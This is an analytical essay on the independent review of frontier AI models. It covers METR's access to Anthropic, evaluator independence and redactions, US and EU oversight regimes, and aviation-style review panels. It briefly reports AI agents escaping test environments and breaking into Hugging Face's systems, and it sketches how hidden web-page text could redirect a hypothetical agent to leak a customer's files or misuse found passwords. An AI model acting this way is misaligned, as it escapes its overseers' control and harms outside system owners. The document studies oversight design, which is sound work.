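METR published two substantial reports on Anthropic on 5 November, but they did not come from the September pledge. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the work behind them was separate and had begun well before the pledge. By early December, the pledge had produced access, a set of rules and the start of some reviews. The team of six does not appear to have published any findings yet.

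### What deeper access revealed

The November reports are still the best evidence of what a reviewer can do with more access. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the main assessment for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

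Outside reviewers could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

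The difference matters because Anthropic's policy treats rapid acceleration as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but says those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public report could have questioned Anthropic's reasoning, as Barrett's team did with DeepMind's, but could not have learned how uncertain the company was.

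### Who chooses the reviewers and who pays them

Anthropic chooses its evaluators and says they must be expert, financially and operationally independent, well informed and free to publish. The independence requirement is hard to reconcile with the choice of Faculty, whose owner, Accenture, also helps Anthropic sell AI tools to businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. Faculty may still do honest work, but Accenture could lose a valuable partner if Faculty wrote a harsh report.

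METR has fewer financial ties. It says on its website that donations fund its work, along with a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. The list gives no amounts, so it does not show how much METR depends on any one donor.

METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. An older rule, which METR's founder described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, allowed such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding.

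The companies give METR large amounts of free computing on their models. METR has acknowledged that this and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of the companies' employees.

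*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that these ties would cause METR to fail the independence rules accountants must follow. It adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The terms Anthropic published a month later give METR no power to stop a release.

METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It criticized Anthropic's reasoning in May, kept its access, and criticized Anthropic's wording in November. Friendship and dependence could still affect smaller choices, such as which question to pursue or how strongly to phrase a doubt. METR and Redwood Research admitted to a related pressure in their report on the Hugging Face breach, saying that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

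METR also depends on several competing companies rather than one. FDA drug advisers with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no bias toward the sponsor. The comparison is loose, though, because a drug company gains when a committee rejects a rival's drug, while AI developers may all prefer reviewers who are easy to work with.

### Secrets and the right to publish

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers stated their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up its competitors. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster and make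 the danger worse.

This argument is serious because METR was studying that very danger. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. METR conceded that readers have to trust its judgment more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It partly made up for this with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that a developer withholding evidence say that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

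Developers also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes proposals to have company employees watch evaluators work, and to bar evaluators from working at more than one laboratory at a time. Anthropic withholds its models' design from METR partly for this reason. METR's team of six must also not share its work with METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

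Outside attackers are also a risk. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

Sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, and that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, while new ones needed its approval until they had built a working relationship.

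On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The month before, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. Private interviews would be especially useful, because an employee is less likely to mention a mistake with a manager listening.

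METR had already tried an arrangement that gave developers less control. For its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

### How few people can do the work

Evaluators told NPR that they often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. According to a voluntary standard that some of them follow, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. METR had half that time for Opus 5.5. Barrett's team needed four months of one person's work to respond once to a published paper.

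METR's website names 25 technical staff, so the six at Anthropic are about a quarter of that group. METR is also assessing a training run at OpenAI and has worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If developers barred anyone who worked for a competitor, it would have to divide its staff among them, and its researchers could no longer compare what they had seen at different companies.

The shortage might give an established evaluator some bargaining power, since Amodei named METR as an example in his pledge and replacing it would be awkward. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", because evaluators have to accept their terms or lose access.

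Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, while admitting the comparison is imperfect. Both see records that the public cannot. But a bank does not choose its examiners, and they have legal authority to act if it ignores their findings.

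## Governments and AI release reviews: who the rules bring in

Government reviewers of AI models in the United States and Britain have much less power than bank examiners. They can test a model only if its developer agrees, and they cannot block its release. The European Union has stronger powers over developers, but it also leaves most pre-release testing to them. In 2026 the White House added both a voluntary review, led by security and finance officials, and an accord under which companies hire their own auditors.

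### The American and British testing institutes

The main US testing body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.

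The center gets access to models through agreements with their developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Those three companies entered agreements in May 2026.

The government picks the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who can test a model before and after its release. Developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). But the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*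 (2026).

The center also has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April it hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress was asking why.

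Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but because the reports are no longer public, outsiders would have trouble noticing if the White House changed the findings.

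A small agency can borrow expertise. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the center. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models. The best answered roughly two thirds of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they had identified a risk of misuse. The partnership gave the center access to chemists it might have struggled to hire, but Scale, which published the results, also does business with AI developers.

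The center would need other specialists to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods measured only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't read the agent's steps can miss a serious mistake. There is no standard process for reviewing those steps yet.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but also depends on companies' consent to test their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September 2026 that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It would have been Anthropic's second refusal within a month. If the reports were right, the British government was left out of reviewing these models even though it had the staff and budget to do so.

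### From the May proposal to the June order

On 4 May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a new way to review AI models before release. A working group of officials and industry executives would develop the options. Under one, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, would oversee the review with the White House's National Cyber Director and the director of national intelligence. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that even a bad result would not necessarily have blocked a release.

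President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that this version cut the period of pre-release access requested from developers from 90 days to about a month.

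The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA on behalf of the defense department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST. The order names no role in the review for the director of national intelligence, who was to help oversee it under the May option. The center that already had testing agreements with five developers isn't named either and is represented only through its parent agency.

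The three agencies first develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does. The order does not authorize a licence or any other compulsory approval, so a developer can skip the review or ignore its result.

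The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such tools. These organizations are among those a hacker with a powerful model would attack, so the order brings in some of the people exposed to the harm. Anthropic had already done something similar by giving a small group, including banks and large technology companies, access to its Mythos model. It announced another 150 organizations on the day Trump signed the order, Fortune (2026) reported.

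A hospital with early access to the model can look for holes in its own systems and repair them, but it has no stated part in deciding how dangerous the model is or whether 30 days is long enough for the repairs. It also gets access after the government's testing period, when its knowledge of old medical equipment that nobody can update is less likely to affect the government's assessment.

The administration completed the detailed framework in early August, a few weeks after AI agents broke into several companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies attended a White House meeting about it that week. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy that the government was keeping the rules private. The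 framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

There are good reasons to hide the test questions, but fewer to hide who takes part. The FAA's manuals are public, so anyone can see that its list of people to invite leaves out passengers, but only the government and the companies it has briefed can check whether the August framework leaves anyone out.

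### The dispute over security agencies as reviewers

The best argument for giving the NSA a leading role is that it has information other reviewers can't get. If its analysts learned that a foreign intelligence service was exploiting an unpublished flaw in water pump control software, they could check whether a new model finds the same flaw, and how quickly. METR's staff could not design that test, because they would not know that the flaw existed. Secrecy also keeps a test useful. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models learn to do well on widely distributed tests, so governments need questions the models have never seen.

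The argument is much weaker outside cybersecurity. The order defines a covered model only by its cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous virus would not qualify for this review. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a move away from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. The omission of safety is significant after a summer in which agents left their test environments without any hacker directing them.

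Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favors secrecy and executive discretion and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An NSA analyst might not check whether a model wrongly marks tenants as bad risks, and would have little reason to know how a housing office uses such a model. The FDA's drug committees have a seat for someone who represents the public, but the June order has no equivalent.

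Security agencies also want to use these models. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing them to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The people who review a model's cyber abilities may therefore work beside colleagues who are waiting to use it. Their findings could still be right, and an agency that plans to rely on a model has a reason to look for its faults. But the FAA's warning about panels whose members all have a vested interest applies here.

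Hatheway criticizes the government for depending on the industry it is reviewing. Writing about the May proposal, she objected to a working group that would design the review with the companies under review. She also noted that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. She proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding, to test models for a fuller range of harms and publish the results.

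Such institutes would be freer to criticize than the NSA, but they would lack its secrets and would still need developers' permission to see unreleased models. The two kinds of reviewer seem better at different things, so the government could have the NSA test for cyberattacks and others test for other harms. In May 2026 it had the beginnings of this arrangement in CAISI, which also worked on biological threats.

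The government may have other ways to stop a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It treats this as separate from the order and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. A company that expects the government to act on the findings of a voluntary review has a reason to keep its models out, but it may also prefer to learn early that officials are worried.

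In October Trump appointed the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", a larger role than the one in the May proposal. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They are to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. This is the widest list of participants in any of the White House's plans. However, the group has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI in general, and consumers will have no part in reviewing particular models.

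### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

Each company promised four layers of control. The first is internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them out of other computer systems. The second is an internal team that checks that these controls work. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and the fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure problems are fixed.

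Under the accord's third layer, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This wording limits what the auditor has to do. For example, if a developer has an alarm that sounds when an agent contacts an unknown server, an auditor can confirm that the alarm works and that someone answers it at night. But if an agent could do the same damage through a server on the approved list, and the developer never thought of this, the alarm would still be operating as intended. A good auditor might mention the gap, but the accord doesn't explicitly make anyone responsible for finding hazards the company has missed.

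The companies choose the auditors. The accord neither sets up a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also doesn't settle what the auditor may see, so that will depend on each contract, as it does for the evaluators already working inside OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the four layers mentions holding back a release. A board committee could presumably hold one back if the company's rules allow it, as OpenAI's do.

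Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) observes. For two months it also had no dates. On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed on some, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
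|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carries a report that still describes the accord as nonbinding. The companies may hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is a little odd. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but would then be checking controls it had helped design.

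The companies will write those standards together at regular meetings, and the accord reserves no place for anyone else. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, so these discussions also carry a legal risk. Inviting outside safety experts and the trusted partners from the June order would not remove that risk, but it would add people who could explain how a failed control could harm people outside the companies.

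The accord also complicates the position of the government's own testers. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing plays if the largest companies are encouraged to hire their own evaluators. CAISSI could check the auditors' work or set their minimum qualifications. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

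### Europe's evaluators and its scientific panel

The EU's AI Act is firmer. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but, as NPR notes, it only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further for companies that choose to sign it. They promise that qualified, independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, will evaluate such models. The two main exceptions are when the developer can show that the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, and when it has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few organizations do this work. The developer still chooses the evaluator, who cannot veto a release.

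The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects the members for their scientific or technical expertise, and developers have no say in the choice. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and must declare their interests publicly. The independence requirement is stricter than the FDA's practice of granting waivers to advisers with financial ties. It also shrinks the pool of candidates, because many people who understand these models work for the companies that build them.

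If panel members suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, they can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can then evaluate the model or appoint panel members to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can ultimately require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The panel itself only advises, however, and developers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

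The selection rules favor scientists over people who use AI at work or suffer when it fails. The Act gives civil society and industry places on a separate advisory forum, which advises on how to apply the law but does not examine models. A nurse who knew how hospital staff use a chatbot could more easily join the forum, where that knowledge would be least likely to affect the assessment of a particular model.

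### Release reviews and company audits

Several American states have begun to regulate AI developers, mostly by requiring safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Illinois also requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. NPR reported at about the same time that no law required outside evaluations of AI. The two accounts can both be correct because an audit differs from an evaluation, at least for the purpose of choosing reviewers.

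A release review examines one model before a particular decision, while a periodic audit examines a company over time, including whether it kept its own rules. If a developer releases a model in March without finishing its biology tests, an auditor who arrives in October can establish that the tests were skipped, and perhaps who approved this, but by then people have been using the model for seven months. A release reviewer could have raised the problem in February, but might never learn that the company had skipped the same tests for its last two models.

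An audit can also cover dangers that a release review comes too late to address, such as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. An auditor who had inspected the company's test environments that spring might have asked how well they were isolated.

Evaluating a model and auditing a company call for different people. A reviewer of a model's biological knowledge should be a biologist who knows which steps of making a pathogen are hard. An auditor needs to follow records, notice what is missing from them, and interview employees who may be nervous. California's process could help developers avoid unqualified auditors, but an auditor who is well qualified to review a company's procedures may be unable to judge whether its biology test was any good. A company that hires one firm for both jobs, as the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" seems to allow, should check that the firm has both kinds of staff.

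Congress could require companies to have their controls checked or to let outsiders examine new models before release. H.R. 6356, a House bill, would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment. The FRONTIER Act, also before Congress, includes independent third-party evaluation and requirements for companies' internal risk management. The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. If Congress simply copied those steps, companies would be legally required to hire someone to check their controls, but they still would not have to let an outsider examine a new model before its release.

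## Comparing the cases, with aviation's membership rules applied to an AI agent

Reviews of aircraft, shuttles, chemical plants, medicines and AI models have differed in who took part, who picked those people and what happened to their objections.

| Case | Who took part | Absent or unheard | Who chose them | Dissent on record? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter Route 4, Washington, 2013–2025 | Controllers and some helicopter pilots, in an informal group | Anyone with the power to change the chart | The controllers themselves | No document found of the proposal to move the route | Midair collision, 67 dead |
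| Boeing 737 MAX software, to 2017 | Boeing engineers and test pilots; separately, FAA staff | Human-factors specialists and airline pilots | Mostly Boeing | One test pilot called a slow response "catastrophic" | Two crashes, 346 dead |
| Challenger, 1986 | Engineers and managers from Thiokol and NASA's Marshall center | Safety staff and the senior officials who approved the launch | Managers at Thiokol and Marshall | Engineers objected aloud, but nobody told the senior officials | Seven dead |
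| Columbia, 2003 | Engineers, shuttle managers and safety staff | Engineers who wanted images; a carbon-panel expert | NASA and its contractors | One engineer wrote a protest but never sent it | Seven dead |
| Texas City trailers, 2004–2005 | A refinery team, for the first trailer | Anyone who could use the siting workbook; the contractors in the trailers | The refinery | None reported | Explosion, 15 dead |
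| FDA drug committees | Scientists, consumer and patient representatives | The industry representative speaks but has no vote | The FDA | Yes, in public votes | The FDA usually follows the advice |
| OpenAI's agent test, July 2026 | Apparently only OpenAI's own staff | Owners of outside systems | OpenAI | Unknown | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Anthropic's staff, then METR | The public, which could not read the private version | Anthropic | Yes, with redactions | METR publicly criticized the wording |

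Newark is not in the table because the available evidence doesn't show who assessed the transfer of its airspace. The table can't show how often a badly chosen panel leads to harm. Investigators examined five of the eight cases because people died, and panels with similar gaps must have met many times without an accident. Hindsight also distorts the third column. After an accident, investigators can usually find someone who knew about the hazard, but before it, that person was one of dozens the organizer could have invited.

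### Four different failures

The failed reviews went wrong in at least four ways. Adding a member would have fixed only one of these, the absence of the right people.

No panel appears to have met on the hazard of Route 4 at Washington. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the Texas City refinery reviewed none of the nine later trailers. Rules about who sits on a panel have no effect if nobody convenes one. The Washington controllers needed a manager who was required to answer their proposal by a fixed date, either by convening a panel or by signing a refusal.

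The team that reviewed the first trailer did meet, but nobody on it could use the siting workbook. An organizer could have foreseen that gap, because the refinery's checklist referred the team to the workbook. It was harder for Boeing to see that it needed a human-factors specialist, because its engineers believed that pilots would quickly recognize the fault.

FAA engineers helped certify the MAX, but Boeing did not tell them how powerful the software had become. Another engineer given the same documents would have known no more. They needed the assumptions behind Boeing's analysis and prompt notice when the design changed. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case also lacked information, but they knew which documents to expect and could report which were missing.

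Thiokol's engineers had the information and objected, but without effect. A written dissent that the decision-maker had to read might have helped, as might a temperature limit that managers could not waive. An objection can also reach the right person and be overruled, as happened before the 2006 shuttle launch. In that case the process worked, even if the decision was wrong.

One accident can involve several of these failures. In the MAX case, a specialist was missing, regulators were uninformed, and a test pilot's alarm did not lead to a safer design. To tell these failures apart, an investigator needs a record of the meeting, including what the members had read. Without such a record for OpenAI's July test, an outsider can't tell whether the planners never thought of other companies' servers or somebody raised the danger and lost the argument.

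### An invented AI agent and its panel

Larkfield, an invented company, wants to sell businesses an AI agent that can browse the web, log in to websites, and write and run code. A typical customer might ask it to collect unpaid invoices from forty suppliers' websites and enter them in the accounts. Larkfield's product team is the change proponent and hopes to release the agent in March.

Hidden text on a web page could instruct the agent to send the customer's files to a stranger. The agent could find a supplier's password in an old email and use it to open records that the customer has no right to see. It could also cause harm while doing what customers ask. Suppose 300 customers schedule the invoice task for nine o'clock on Monday, and each agent opens 200 pages on the same small supplier's site. The site receives 60,000 requests in a few minutes and crashes, though no single customer would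 notice anything odd about its own 200 pages. Safety engineers call this a common mode failure, which McDermid and colleagues describe as systems failing in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design.

The FAA's air traffic manual would give Larkfield a short list of stakeholders, limited to people with one of its four jobs. The agency-wide order, 8040.4C, would give a longer list if Larkfield applied the words "could be affected" to everyone, but the FAA itself doesn't apply them that broadly.

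| Possible participant | Narrow definition | "Could be affected" | What this person could tell the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who will launch the agent | Yes, they implement the change | Yes | How quickly they could withdraw it |
| Deputy of the executive who signs | Yes, for the office accepting the risk | Yes | Which conditions the executive could enforce |
| Security engineers | Yes, they build new safeguards | Yes | Which limits on web access would work |
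| Monitoring staff | Yes, they affirm existing safeguards | Yes | How many alerts they can read at night |
| Customers' system administrators | Only if the panel gives them a safeguard to carry out | Yes | Which permissions customers really grant |
| Owners of outside computer systems | No | Yes | How the agent's traffic looks from their side, and whom Larkfield should call |
| Maintainers of free software that the agent may alter | No | Yes | How they check contributions, and how many they can handle |
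| People whose records the agent handles | No | Yes | Which errors would hurt them, and how long they would take to notice |

A panel drawn from the narrow list could still consider harm to outsiders. Any competent security engineer can imagine a supplier's site crashing, but is less likely to know that the supplier's one technician works only on Tuesdays, or that the site blocks automated visitors by name and will treat this agent as an ordinary browser. These facts affect how likely the crash is and how long it would last. The customers' administrators are in the same position as the private pilots in the radio beacon example.

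Read literally, the wider wording has no limit, because the agent could affect almost any website. Larkfield could follow the FAA's advice to seat no more than one person from each group, and would then have a panel of eight. The software maintainer might attend for an hour as an expert.

The wider wording also fails if the product team first decides what the agent can reach. If the team says the agent can reach only approved sites, nobody invites the owners of other sites, because it seems they could not be affected. OpenAI's planners relied on a similar barrier before the breach of Hugging Face. Larkfield should therefore draw up its invitation list as if its main barrier had failed, then let the panel judge how likely that failure is.

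### Who could represent the public

The people named in a customer's files cannot elect a delegate, but a panel could invite people who already handle complaints for others. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tried this in a Dutch city that uses software to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. Their eight participants were four city employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office (which mediates between citizens and the city) and two from civil society organizations.

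The researchers used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding danger in how people, organizations and machines control one another, as well as in parts that break. They began with a map of the welfare system based mainly on the city's public register of algorithms. At two workshops, six of the participants each spent forty minutes correcting the map alone and another forty comparing notes. The researchers then combined the six maps and did the rest of the analysis themselves.

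Each group contributed something different. City staff explained which politicians approve the software. A member of a civil society organization doubted that caseworkers were free to overrule it, since they might be short of time and have to justify every disagreement in writing. Someone from the ombudsman's office asked what would happen if a citizen's data were out of date. The researchers combined these last two points into a scenario where the software uses old data, the caseworker trusts the result, and an eligible person loses benefits. They also found that the city's internal assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached".

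de Troya and colleagues conclude that the participants revealed hazards that the register alone could not. That is a low bar, because the register is a short public description, and a team of experts with the internal documents might have found the same hazards. No welfare claimant took part either. The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map, and one of them said that their work was about people rather than systems. The exercise may have suited them badly. A person who hears complaints all day might contribute more by describing the three worst than by correcting a diagram of departments.

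For Larkfield, a good representative of small website owners would be someone who handles abuse reports at a large hosting company and has seen hundreds of sites overwhelmed. A consumer or privacy organization could send someone who helps people correct false records. Larkfield should ask both about financial ties. The hosting company may also be its supplier, and the consumer or privacy organization may receive industry funding, just as drug companies fund many of the patient groups whose members sit on FDA committees.

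### What research on AI hazard analysis says about participants

Most of the research concerns how to analyze an AI system rather than who should do it. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no structured method for finding hazards. He proposed STPA, in which analysts identify the losses to prevent and then map who controls what. For each instruction that one part of the system gives another, they ask whether it could be dangerous to withhold it, give it, give it at the wrong time or apply it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

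One of the instructions in Larkfield's system comes from the customer's administrator, who can cut off the agent's access. The administrator might never do it, do it halfway through an update and leave the accounts inconsistent, do it an hour too late, or restore access before anyone has fixed the fault. To find out how likely each of these is, an analyst has to ask an administrator, so the map also shows whom to invite to the panel.

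But an analyst using the map will mainly find people who control something, much as with the FAA's narrow definition. People who only bear the harm enter the analysis at the start, when somebody decides whose losses count. In Mylius's example of an agent used inside an AI company, all six losses are the company's, including reputational damage and fines, and the internet lies outside the system boundary. He chose a narrow case to demonstrate the method and notes that a full analysis might include other people's losses. If Larkfield copied the example unchanged, a supplier's crashed website would count only if it led to bad publicity or a lawsuit.

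Mylius suggests that a developer assign one or two people to a trial instead of convening a panel. They would question colleagues who know the system in detail and then have their findings reviewed. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose removal would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Interviewing people separately keeps them from conforming to the group's opinion. But they also never hear each other, so a disagreement like the one over Route 4 could go unnoticed unless the analyst asked both sides the same question.

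In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA for AI in a guideline called PHASE. They tried it on an automatic insulin system, text-to-image tools and software that warns of blood infections in premature babies. The lead author did the analyses and gathered information differently each time. For the infection software, she relied on a published paper and conversations with the software's developers, while for the image tools she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with fifteen.

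The infection software could go wrong if the people collecting its training data never asked physicians which data mattered, so leaving someone out was a hazard long before release. The analysis also showed that a person's role can change with the rules they work under. If a hospital only offers physicians the warning, they are in charge, but if it requires them to act on it, the software in effect controls them. Larkfield would need to know whether its customers let their clerks reject the agent's entries, and the clerks are the best people to ask.

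The guideline recommends an interdisciplinary team. Because an analyst's values affect the result, Rismani and colleagues also suggest having several analysts, or deliberately diverse ones, work on the same system and compare their lists. This is sensible, given how little the two hospital teams' lists overlapped. The user study was a pilot with students on a graduate course, alongside workshops and tutorials, and the researchers used the feedback to improve the guideline. Such feedback can make instructions clearer, but it does not show whether a mixed team finds more hazards.

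Practitioners had noticed the membership problem earlier. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. One research scientist said one of the biggest challenges was who is in the room. An AI ethicist worried that the team applied an American view to products used worldwide. A product manager said the gaps persisted because people with the right expertise usually work elsewhere, so a team has to find them, bring them in and explain the product before they can help.

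These interviews date from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and most of the participants worked for large companies. They heard only about five minutes' explanation of each safety method before giving an opinion. They generally welcomed the methods' structure but doubted that their employers would reward anyone for using them. The smaller study *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), based on eight half-hour interviews, reported more pessimistic findings. According to Rismani and colleagues' summary, existing tools could not readily support machine learning, and the pace of development and a lack of incentives were obstacles.

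### Five objections to borrowing from aviation

An AI developer might accept all this and still say that a panel designed for runways won't work for its models. The most obvious reason is secrecy, since an outside member could take a valuable method to a competitor or learn how to misuse the model.

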